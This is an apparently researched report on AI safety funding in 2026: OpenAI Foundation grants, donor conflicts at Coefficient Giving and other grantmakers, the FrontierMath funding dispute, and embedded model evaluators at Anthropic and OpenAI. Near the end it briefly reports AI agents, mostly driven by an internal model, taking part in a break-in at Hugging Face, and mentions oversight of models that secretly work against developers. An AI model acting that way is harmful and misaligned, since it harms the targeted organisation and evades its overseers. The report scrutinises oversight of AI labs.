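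The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, up from $7.6 million in OpenAI's 2024 tax filing and $2.6 million in its 2023 filing. The 2025 total was about 0.025% of the Foundation's assets. 凤凰网 reports that the Foundation has since approved $1 billion in commitments over the latest eight months and has already paid out several hundred million dollars.

Very little of the Foundation's 2025 money went to AI safety. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million for 208 community nonprofits, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). These grants, which made up almost all of the year's total, supported work such as AI literacy, job training for young people and mental health care for veterans.

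The Foundation's larger programmes began in 2026:

| Programme | Sums announced | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| AI resilience | Over $130M, which the Foundation was finalising in June 2026 | Not named in the announcement |
| Life sciences and curing diseases | A first $100M in April 2026 | Work on diseases such as Alzheimer's |
| Community grants (the People-First AI Fund) | $40.5M in December 2025, $9.5M in June 2026 and $50M in October 2026 | 208 nonprofits in the first round and 163 in October 2026, including Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance, Nashville Jazz Workshop and Honolulu Civil Beat |

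The sums for 2026 add up to about $290 million, less than a third of the $1 billion in recent commitments. The Foundation also has a programme on jobs and the economy, and in September it announced projects on health data, voice technology and forecasts for small farmers. OpenAI the company makes separate grants. For example, Semafor reported that the company gave $1 million, plus credits for using its models, to 14 policy projects.

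"AI resilience" is the programme closest to AI safety, but the two are not the same. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who moved to the Foundation in March 2026, runs it. In Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, he describes four areas:

- **Biological threats:** making engineered pandemics harder to start and easier to detect and contain.
- **Cybersecurity:** protecting important organisations that cannot afford strong defences.
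- **Model safety:** keeping AI systems truthful, reliable and under human control.
- **Young people:** studying how AI affects their learning, relationships and development.

Only model safety is clearly AI safety research. The first two areas overlap with AI safety when the threat comes from advanced AI, while research on children's learning is mostly separate. Zaremba did not say how much each area would receive. An even split of the $130 million would give model safety about $33 million, less than Coefficient gave Redwood Research in a single grant in November 2025.

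This also affects the outside estimate that the Foundation would give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026. Its giving would reach that figure only if the resilience programme nearly doubled its June total and all four areas counted as safety. Spending on technical safety alone is probably much lower. The Foundation could easily clear this up by publishing its resilience grants and their amounts.

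Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought the benefits of AI depended mainly on solving alignment, and that the Foundation now sees this as only one part of the problem. He also calls for independent institutions to evaluate models and for public systems to verify that companies deploy them safely. A sceptic could say that the broader goal makes it easier to spend a lot without funding anyone who might embarrass OpenAI. Grants to strong, independent evaluators would be good evidence that Zaremba is serious about outside scrutiny, especially if those evaluators went on to criticise OpenAI.

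### Is the Foundation giving too little?

Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) announced the Foundation's initial commitment of $25 billion to health and AI resilience. He did not say how the Foundation would divide the money or when it would spend it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026) reported the first yearly spending target, $1 billion for 2026.

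The Not For Private Gain campaign considers that target too low. The 5% payout rule for private foundations would require more than $8 billion a year on $167 billion in assets. But the rule doesn't bind public charities, and Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar at UCLA, explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why the Foundation is still one. The campaign's better argument is that much of the safety money should be spent now, because Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

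The Foundation also has good reasons not to spend $8 billion in the first year. It made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and its wealth is almost entirely in shares of a company that has not yet listed. Meeting a $1 billion target within months suggests it can move reasonably fast. But few AI safety organisations could quickly absorb billions of dollars, so the amount going to safety matters more than the overall payout rate.

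OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). A listing would make it easier for the Foundation to sell its shares. It would also bring in many new shareholders who want higher profits. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation and its safety committee will keep their powers.

Another concern is that the Foundation may pay for things the company would otherwise buy. In June 2026 it became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute company money to it. If OpenAI would have done the same without the Foundation's grant, the grant mostly saved its shareholders money and made little difference to the project.

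### Community grants and EyesOnOpenAI

Before the restructuring, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of Californian charities, foundations and labour groups, urged Bonta to protect the nonprofit's assets, which it wanted controlled by people independent of the company. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta responding to a petition against its plans, OpenAI said it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". It added that many of the petition's legal arguments would fail if the facts were presented fairly.

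Critics have since objected to the Foundation giving grants to members of the coalition, fearing that charities will hesitate to criticise a funder they hope will give them another grant. Community grants averaged about $195,000 in the first round and $307,000 in October 2026, which is a lot of money for a small local group. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* describes wider unease among nonprofits about what the Foundation will do next.

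The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) stresses that the grants are unrestricted and that recipients can use any company's AI tools, or none. This answers the suspicion that the fund exists to find customers for OpenAI, but not the worry that the grants buy recipients' silence about the company. Refusing to fund any group that had criticised OpenAI would be worse, though. A fair test would compare what coalition members said about OpenAI before and after they received grants, with members who received nothing as a control group. Nobody appears to have done this, so the claim that the grants bought silence remains unproven.

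### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Musk, one of OpenAI's main early donors, sued in 2024. He argued that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed its charitable purpose and enriched themselves by turning it towards profit. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, where Kolter and Taylor testified about the Foundation.

On 18 May, after less than two hours of discussion, a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* gives the time limits as three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury's role was advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims.

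The verdict therefore does not establish whether OpenAI broke its promises as a charity. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jurors also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped in any breach or whether, as OpenAI argued, Musk's own conduct should count against him. The result does not show that the restructuring was lawful or that Musk would have won if he had sued earlier.

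Musk said he would appeal to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult, because when his time to sue ran out was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. No ruling on an appeal appears to have followed, so the dismissal stands. Both attorneys general can enforce their agreements with OpenAI whatever happens to Musk's claims.

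## How do grantmakers handle donors' conflicts of interest?

Most AI safety researchers apply to a grantmaker, whose staff decide what to recommend, and never deal directly with a donor who owns part of an AI company. This separation can protect a grant from the donor's private interests, but much depends on who can overrule the staff and whether the grantmaker's conflict-of-interest rules cover donors. The usual remedy for a conflict is recusal, which means the person with the conflict takes no part in the decision.

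### How Coefficient Giving approves a grant

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages:

1. A staff member called a grant investigator identifies a possible recipient and writes a short case for senior colleagues.
2. If they agree, the investigator researches the proposal, typically for one to three months.
3. The investigator sends a fuller write-up to a manager and senior leaders, who often decide within two weeks. Their approval is only conditional.
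4. Coefficient recommends the grant to whichever body holds the money, such as Good Ventures, Coefficient's own public charity or an outside provider of donor-advised funds. That body carries out legal checks and makes the formal decision.
5. After payment, the investigator may ask for progress updates, commonly every six months.

Coefficient does not describe a donor veto over individual grants. Good Ventures can legally refuse a recommendation but seems to do so very rarely. Over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have received funding, and recipients themselves asked to cancel or postpone most of the rest. This is only weak evidence that the donors stay out of decisions, because staff might not propose grants they expect the donors to refuse.

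Moskovitz and Tuna have more influence earlier in the process, when staff choose grants. According to Coefficient's page on its structure, the couple hold two of the four seats on the board of the company that employs its grant investigators, and Tuna chairs the board. The other two members are Berger and Elie Hassenfeld, who runs GiveWell.

They also decide which subjects their money supports. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several subjects, including the welfare of wild animals and the possible moral status of AI systems. Staff could then recommend grants in those areas only if they found another donor. There is no sign that the couple's Anthropic shares influenced the decision.

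Coefficient and the couple appear to make the largest budget decisions together. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced new global health funding "in partnership with Good Ventures". Reid wrote that they are spending faster now partly because both expect much more philanthropic money to arrive in the next few years. Some of Coefficient's planning therefore already depends on other people's AI wealth.

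Coefficient has also been trying to approve grants faster. Its giving to technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Berger writes that it changed the approval process for a large call for proposals so that staff could move faster. Some senior staff can also make "discretionary" grants from a small pool without the standard approval. Speed is valuable if dangerous AI could arrive soon, but if these routes involve fewer reviewers, fewer people could notice a conflict.

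Coefficient publishes a record of its grants. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) cites an entry that states the recipient, the exact amount and the subject of the work. Outsiders do not normally see the internal write-up, reviewers' doubts or staff's declared conflicts. Open Philanthropy told readers more in 2017, when it disclosed Karnofsky's personal ties to OpenAI researchers.

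### What the written policy covers

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* publicly summarizes internal rules that apply to all "team members". It defines a conflict of interest as a conflict between "an individual's private interests" and their duties at Coefficient.

Each grant investigator at Coefficient must keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could create a conflict, and update it at least once a year. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and anyone who supports the investigator financially. Coefficient's lawyers then recommend a remedy. The investigator may only have to tell the other approvers about the conflict, or Coefficient may bring in an independent reviewer or require recusal. The choice depends partly on how serious the conflict is and whether someone else can do the review.

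The policy also bars staff from personally trading shares in companies on a restricted list or trading on confidential information. This matters more now that Anthropic is listed and anyone can buy its shares. The public summary does not name the restricted companies or specify whether staff may keep shares they already own.

These are sensible rules for staff, but they don't deal with the wealth of Coefficient's donors. The summary doesn't mention Anthropic or the donors' holdings. It is also unclear whether Moskovitz and Tuna, as board members, count as team members. The full internal policy may cover more.

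The policy should work well for a conflict like the one in Berger's family. His wife joined MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, as a research manager in December 2025. Coefficient first funded MATS in 2019, with a $250,000 grant, and Berger's annual letter presents it as one of Coefficient's most successful early bets. He disclosed his wife's job in a footnote to the letter, but did not say whether he recuses himself from decisions about MATS. If he does, that removes most of the problem, although the colleagues who decide instead still report to him.

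### Karnofsky's ties to Anthropic

Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Fortune (2025) reported that he joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 and that the company had not announced the hire. His work there included the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards Anthropic's models need as they become more capable.

He does not appear to have a current role at Coefficient. In April 2026 he was not on the board of the company that employs its grantmaking staff or the board of its separate research organisation.

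Karnofsky's conflict of interest was more serious while he still worked at Open Philanthropy, because he was then a senior figure at the largest funder of outside AI safety work and his wife was an Anthropic founder. He was open about the marriage, mentioned his wife's 80% pledge online, and wrote that he planned to be "highly transparent" about the conflict.

Ellen, the AI Safety Camp organiser who criticised Tallinn's investments, has written that Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest in Anthropic. If so, Karnofsky was advising on an investment in his wife's company. Grantmaking rules might not have applied, since Moskovitz was buying shares rather than making a grant. But the advice could have mattered more than any single grant, because the investment gave Open Philanthropy's main donor a stake in a company whose safety the organisation's grantees would later examine.

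Like Karnofsky, Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained that he was leaving after almost seven years to help design Claude's character and the written principles behind it. He said he was speaking only for himself, but had shared the text with both organisations' communications staff before publishing it. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes Anthropic's ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose flagship organisations include GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, as "challenging to fully map".

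These moves may do a lot of good if people who worry about AI gain influence inside a frontier lab. But grantmaking staff who might want a job at a lab also have a mild incentive not to antagonise it. Berger says that some people whom Coefficient tries to recruit think safety work at a large AI company would be about as useful, and that they could earn millions of dollars a year there. The policy's list includes former employers but does not specifically mention possible future ones, though it has a general category for other interests.

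### "Definitely not the Anthropic Foundation"

When Smith told Berger that some people see Coefficient as the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger answered, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Smith had mentioned the hostility between the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Berger said he did not think Coefficient had the same personal stakes in those discussions as the others involved.

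He is right that the money has so far come mostly from Facebook. (Facebook's parent company, Meta, also builds advanced AI, so any shares the couple still hold in it create another conflict of interest.) But he was answering a question about impressions, and the impression has some basis. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main vehicles for the new AI money.

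Berger is much less sure how large that role will be. He told Smith that Coefficient has "basically no idea" how much it will receive, because Anthropic's donors are separate individuals. In his Asterisk conversation with Reich, he expected new donors to defer to organisations like his for "well under 50 percent" of the money. Roughly half belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which makes its own decisions. He thought some of the other donors would sometimes listen to Coefficient and others would not listen at all.

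A large number of donors would make Coefficient less dependent on any one of them, and a single employee donor who disliked a grant could do little to stop it. But if most of the donors held Anthropic shares, a grant that seriously threatened Anthropic's business could upset many of them at once.

This could affect Coefficient's decisions even before the money arrives. It has expanded the team that works with outside donors from two people to ten. In his annual letter, Berger warns that working with more donors will bring "a natural and somewhat appropriate temptation" towards caution, and says he wants Coefficient to keep making unusual bets. There is no public evidence that Coefficient has turned down a grant to avoid offending Anthropic's staff, but outsiders probably wouldn't hear about it if it had.

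Coefficient also makes its own investments, some of them in AI. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced that the foundation would receive equity from these investments. This commitment gives Coefficient less reason to favour the companies, but still some, because it has supported the foundation for 15 years and wants it to have more money. It is unclear whether any of the companies is a frontier lab.

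### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a procedure called the S-process, which gives several outside recommenders a formal role in dividing his money. The fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement* explains that recommenders and funders both enter "marginal value functions", which specify how much good the next dollar would do after a given amount has been spent.

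For each applicant, a recommender states how valuable the first dollar would be, how quickly the value of further dollars falls, and the point at which more money would be useless. Recommenders then discuss their numbers and adjust them. The funder rates the recommenders in a similar way, stating how valuable it would be to let each of them direct the next dollar. An algorithm combines these numbers into a proposed list of grants.

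Suppose a funder has $400,000 to give in steps of $100,000. The applicants are a research lab and a campaign to restrict AI companies. Ana, the first recommender, likes the lab and sees no value in the campaign. Ben, the second, thinks both are useful but is especially keen on the campaign.

| Each further $100,000 | Ana's value for the lab | Ana's value for the campaign | Ben's value for the lab | Ben's value for the campaign | Funder's value for deferring to Ana | Funder's value for deferring to Ben |
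|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Second | 6 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Third | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

In a simplified version of the algorithm, each step goes to the recommender whom the funder values most at that point, and that recommender spends it where it would do the most good in their view:

1. The funder's highest number is 10, for Ana. She gives $100,000 to the lab.
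2. The next highest is 9, for Ben. He gives $100,000 to the campaign.
3. The next is 8, for Ana. She gives the lab a second $100,000, which she values at 6.
4. The last is 7, for Ben. He values a second $100,000 for the campaign at 7 and a third $100,000 for the lab at 4, so he chooses the campaign.

Each applicant gets $200,000. If the fund had averaged the two recommenders' numbers and spent each step on the highest average, the lab would have received $300,000 and the campaign $100,000. The S-process deliberately favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone likes, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*.

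When several recommenders can each fund an applicant, one sceptic cannot block the grant, which helps unpopular applicants, including critics of AI companies. Recusal also does less harm to an applicant's chances, because a recommender with a conflict can leave that applicant's numbers blank and the others can still fund it.

But the funder has a lot of power over the result. If the funder in the example trusts Ben half as much, Ben's numbers fall to 4.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5. Ana then directs three of the four steps, so the lab gets $300,000 and the campaign gets $100,000. If Ben's numbers fall to a third of the original, Ana directs all four steps and the campaign gets nothing. The funder doesn't have to reject the campaign or even express an opinion about it in either case. Someone who saw only the final grants could not tell whether the funder doubted Ben's judgment or wanted to protect an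 investment.

Funders also made final adjustments to the grant amounts themselves in the first half of 2020, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H1 S-process recommendations announcement*. The 2022 announcement says they may make grants that the S-process did not endorse. The S-process is therefore best understood as structured advice to Tallinn, who can overrule it. It probably still limits him, since he would have little reason to recruit recommenders and then routinely ignore them.

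The fund publishes a list of its recommended grants. A copy held by Longterm Wiki shows each grant's funding round, donor, recipient, amount and purpose. For example, one 2025 entry shows $79,000 from Tallinn for a project called Algorithm Design. Because the list names donors, a reader who knows what Tallinn has invested in can look for possible conflicts.

### How four grantmakers compare

Longview Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences are harder to assess. Longview advises many separate donors, so one rule may not cover all of its giving. Schmidt Sciences depends mainly on one couple, Eric and Wendy Schmidt, so it resembles Good Ventures more than a fund with many donors.

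| | Coefficient Giving | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Longview Philanthropy | Schmidt Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of donors' stakes | The public policy does not require it | Tallinn discusses his investments publicly, but not their present size | Clients' holdings are mostly unknown | Anthropic named Schmidt as an investor in 2021; present size undisclosed |
| Recusal | Written rules for staff; no public rule for donors | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
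| Donor veto | None described, but Good Ventures formally approves its own grants | Funders set the weights and have adjusted final amounts | Individual clients decide on their own gifts | Unclear |
| Publication of grants | Recipient, amount and subject | Donor, recipient, amount and purpose | Unclear for private clients' gifts | Has named recipients of its AI safety programme |

A grantmaker marked "unclear" in the table may still have a rule. Coefficient may look better than the others on recusal partly because it has published more about itself.

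None of the four grantmakers is known to publish a regular statement of what its main donors own. This gap seems more important than the differences in their procedures, because outsiders cannot judge whether a donor should have stepped out of a decision without knowing what the donor stood to gain. For example, there is no public evidence that the unnamed nonprofit that received Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares is connected to Coefficient, but outsiders cannot rule this out.

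### Which conflicts can recusal cure?

Recusal works best when one person has a conflict and a capable colleague does not. An investigator whose sister runs an applicant organisation can pass the application to a colleague, and Berger can leave decisions about MATS to someone else. The grantmaker then loses some knowledge of the applicant but can still make a decision that outsiders have reason to trust.

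Recusal works less well when most of the qualified people know each other. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes this criticism of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI companies' models. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of the companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself from all work on Anthropic if it had to meet the legal standard of independence for financial auditors. Under that standard, an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted.

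Coefficient has a similar problem when it chooses reviewers for technical AI safety grants. The people who understand a proposal best have often worked or lived with the applicants, or may want to work at the same labs. Excluding all of them would leave reviewers who know much less about the subject. For these looser ties, disclosure and a second reviewer from another field are probably more realistic than recusal.

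Conflicts at the top of the organisation are even harder to manage. Moskovitz or Tuna could leave the room while Coefficient's board discussed Anthropic, but staff would still know who supplies most of the money and who sits on the board that oversees them, and could work out for themselves which grants might be unwelcome. Moskovitz has publicly called for Anthropic to slow down, which suggests that he would not punish staff for funding its critics. But this reassurance depends on one donor's views, which could change.

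Recusal cannot help much when the grantmaker's whole budget depends on the company a grant would affect. Suppose a donor holds $10 billion in shares of one AI company and gives away 10% of their value each year, or $1 billion. The grantmaker is considering a $5 million grant to a campaign that will lower the company's value by 5% if it succeeds. Success would reduce the donor's holding by $500 million and the yearly budget by $50 million, ten times the size of the grant.

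The donor and every employee who owns shares in the company can recuse themselves from the decision. The remaining staff still work for an organisation that will have $50 million less to spend each year. Colleagues who work on malaria or animal welfare have the same interest, even if they have never met anyone from the company. Members of an independent panel could decide without worrying about their own jobs, but they might still care about the other projects that the money would have paid for.

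TNW points out that switching to another kind of AI money would not solve the conflict of interest. Founders' shares, employees' shares and company budgets all come from the same few companies. A mixture of Anthropic and OpenAI money would help when a grant threatened only one of the two companies. It would help much less with a grant for strict limits on all frontier AI, because such limits could lower the value of both.

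The conflict shrinks only if the budget depends less on the shares. If the donor in the example sold nine-tenths of the holding and invested the proceeds outside AI, the same 5% fall would cost $50 million in assets and $5 million a year in giving, about as much as the grant. The donor would also lose most of the benefit of mission hedging. Anthropic's founders and many of its staff cannot yet sell on a large scale because of the lockup.

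## What happens when AI companies pay for safety work directly?

AI companies also pay for outside safety work themselves, without a grantmaker choosing the recipients. They award grants and fellowships, give researchers free use of their models, hire firms to evaluate those models, and buy shares in safety start-ups. A company usually cares more about the results than a donor who owns some of its shares. It may also control the models and internal records that the research needs, which gives it influence even over people who refuse its money.

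### Grants, fellowships and free access

In December 2023 OpenAI, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, offered $10 million for outside research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI chose the recipients, who could get between $100,000 and $2 million each. Five months later it broke up the internal team behind the programme. The grants were probably useful, but researchers could not safely plan careers around a second round.

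Digital Trends' *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI* describes Anthropic's mid-2024 offer to pay outside developers for new tests of advanced AI capabilities. Governments and rival companies can use good tests too, but a company that decides which tests to pay for has some influence over which dangers people will be able to measure.

Anthropic's fellowships for safety researchers last about four months and pay $3,850 a week, plus around $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $125,000 per fellow in total. Anthropic chooses the fellows, and its own researchers supervise them. Anthropic says that over 80% of the first group produced papers and over 40% went on to join the company full-time. That hiring rate is what one would expect if Anthropic funds the research partly to recruit, though its competitors can also read the papers.

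Free access to AI models can be worth more than a grant. AI companies charge for their models by the token, a small chunk of text, and OpenAI's standard programme for outside researchers offers up to $1,000 of credit. Evaluators, outside organisations that test a company's models or safeguards, can get far more. METR has never accepted funding from an AI company but uses "significant free tokens" from several. If a company withdrew its support, a donor could pay for the tokens but could not provide access to the company's unreleased models.

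Under most of these programmes, it is unclear who owns the results or whether the company can ask a researcher to hold back a paper. Individual agreements probably cover both points, but the companies do not appear to have published them.

### Joint funds

Several companies can pool their money so that no single one chooses the recipients. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million in October 2023. Tallinn and Schmidt contributed, as did two foundations with no obvious stake in a frontier lab. An independent nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first, but the Forum took over in 2025. This weakens one of the main reasons for pooling the money, because the companies' own trade body now manages it.

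The Alignment Project is further from the companies' control. The UK government's AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million. It grew to £27 million in February 2026, when OpenAI added £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The institute selects the projects and can give each one up to £1 million. OpenAI said its contribution would not influence the selection. There is no sign that any corporate backer can veto a project, though the institute relies on the same companies for early access to their models.

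Anthropic could not easily use either fund to reward researchers who praise Claude. But pooling companies' money has the same weakness as holding shares in several AI companies, because strict limits on frontier AI would threaten all the corporate backers at once.

### FrontierMath

OpenAI's payment to Epoch AI shows how much the terms of a contract can matter. In November 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, an AI benchmark made up of very hard mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped write. The best models at the time solved under 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 25%. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

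Many of the mathematicians had not known this. A contractor for Epoch complained about it online in January 2025, and TechCrunch reported the dispute. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said six major contributors had told her they did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access to the benchmark. Most of the six were not sure they would have taken part if they had known.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied that Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. He called this a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and most of the solutions, but Epoch was withholding the solutions to about 50 as a check. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the material. Neither side appears to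 have disclosed the price.

Epoch could therefore publish its benchmark but could not tell readers who had paid for it. Meanwhile, OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark, which it owned and had most of the answers to. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, but OpenAI had used a different version, more computing power and a different set of problems. Neither OpenAI's access to the answers nor Epoch's result is evidence that OpenAI cheated.

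Some later evidence counts against cheating. Epoch reported in January 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 10 of the 20 hardest-tier problems that Epoch had withheld from OpenAI, but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see. A model that had memorised the answers should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see. Outsiders could make this comparison only because Epoch had withheld some of the problems.

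Besiroglu promised that future contributors would learn about funding and data access at the start. OpenAI also commissioned the tier with the hardest problems, and Epoch has since stated which of those problems OpenAI can see. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. The largest recent entry is $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, about a third of a three-year grant. This is an improvement, but the list covers donations, so it might not include a commission like OpenAI's.

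### Anthropic's contract with Accenture

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. The first firm Anthropic named for this was the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be at least $200 million a year, more than half of what Coefficient committed to all AI safety work in 2025.

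Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company would prefer pooled or government money, which it says does not exist yet. This describes the problem fairly, but a company with $1 billion to spend could have offered to start a pool.

Accenture also has a commercial interest in Claude's success. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group to help Accenture's clients use Claude, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on it. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc. A finding that scared clients away from Claude could cost Accenture much more than the evaluation fee. Even if the whole $200 million went to Accenture, it would be under 0.3% of the firm's revenue of roughly $70 billion a year.

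Accenture could reply that its clients would be furious if it missed a serious flaw in a product it had recommended. Financial auditors rely on a similar argument, since the companies they audit also pay them. But US law bars the auditor of a listed company from selling it many kinds of consulting, because legislators did not trust reputation alone to keep auditors honest.

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the evaluations. Tallinn's donation to Faculty is old and there is no sign that it affects the firm's work, but it is another example of how few people and organisations this field can draw on.

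### What can evaluators see and publish?

In October 2026, a team of six from METR became the next group to enter Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied equipment and workspace. METR will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but it cannot veto what METR publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

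OpenAI followed in November with four assessors. Besides METR, it chose Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that investigates how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models. All four are allowed to publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

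| Evaluator and host | Team or length | Payment from the host | Limits on publication | AI company among its shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | None, but free tokens, equipment and workspace | Narrow redactions, no veto | None; METR is a nonprofit |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Five-year plan | Yes | Weaker rights than METR has | None known |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | None, but free tokens | Redactions and requests for delay | None |
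| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Unclear | Redactions and requests for delay; limits on using what employees say | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | None, but OpenAI covers computing | Redactions and requests for delay; nothing about internal-only models | None; Transluce is a nonprofit |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Redactions and requests for delay | Anthropic |

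*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms for Transluce's work. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any requests for more access. Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

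The restriction on internal models leaves out some of the most important cases. An internal model was responsible for most of the agents' activity in the July break-in at Hugging Face. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an unreleased model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Apollo's problem is different because it cannot publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Suppose an engineer mentions that a safety monitor was switched off for a month. If OpenAI will not confirm this and Apollo cannot find other evidence, Apollo cannot report the claim, but it can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding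 is unfavourable.

Apollo Research treats this right to describe its own limits as essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR similarly opened its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with a statement on whether the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. Readers need such statements to tell a censored report from an uncensored one, but they still have to trust the evaluator's judgment of what was important.

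Critics say OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised in September, when he also spoke of "employee-like access". Transluce agrees that its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and thinks the partners are well chosen, but agrees that it falls short of what Altman promised.

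The arrangement at Anthropic looks clearly better for the evaluator, but it also depends on the company's consent. Anthropic has compared METR's staff with the examiners who work inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank cannot remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic can revoke METR's access whenever it likes. He also thinks METR has too few staff for the job. Anthropic would get bad publicity if it ended the arrangement, and as a listed company it might have to explain the decision to investors. That gives METR some protection, though much less than a law would.

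METR does publish findings that can cause its hosts trouble. In early November, it published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own model development, and NPR reports that this led to calls for new regulation. This is fairly good evidence of independence, but it would be stronger if the finding had been plainly bad for business. A report that Anthropic's AI greatly accelerates research could also have impressed investors two weeks before the company's listing.

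### Who refuses company money?

METR has the strictest known funding policy. It refuses payment from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier labs. The ban on employee donations is newer. METR's founder, Barnes, earlier described a policy that allowed gifts from lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. The change matters more now that Anthropic's staff have billions of dollars to give away.

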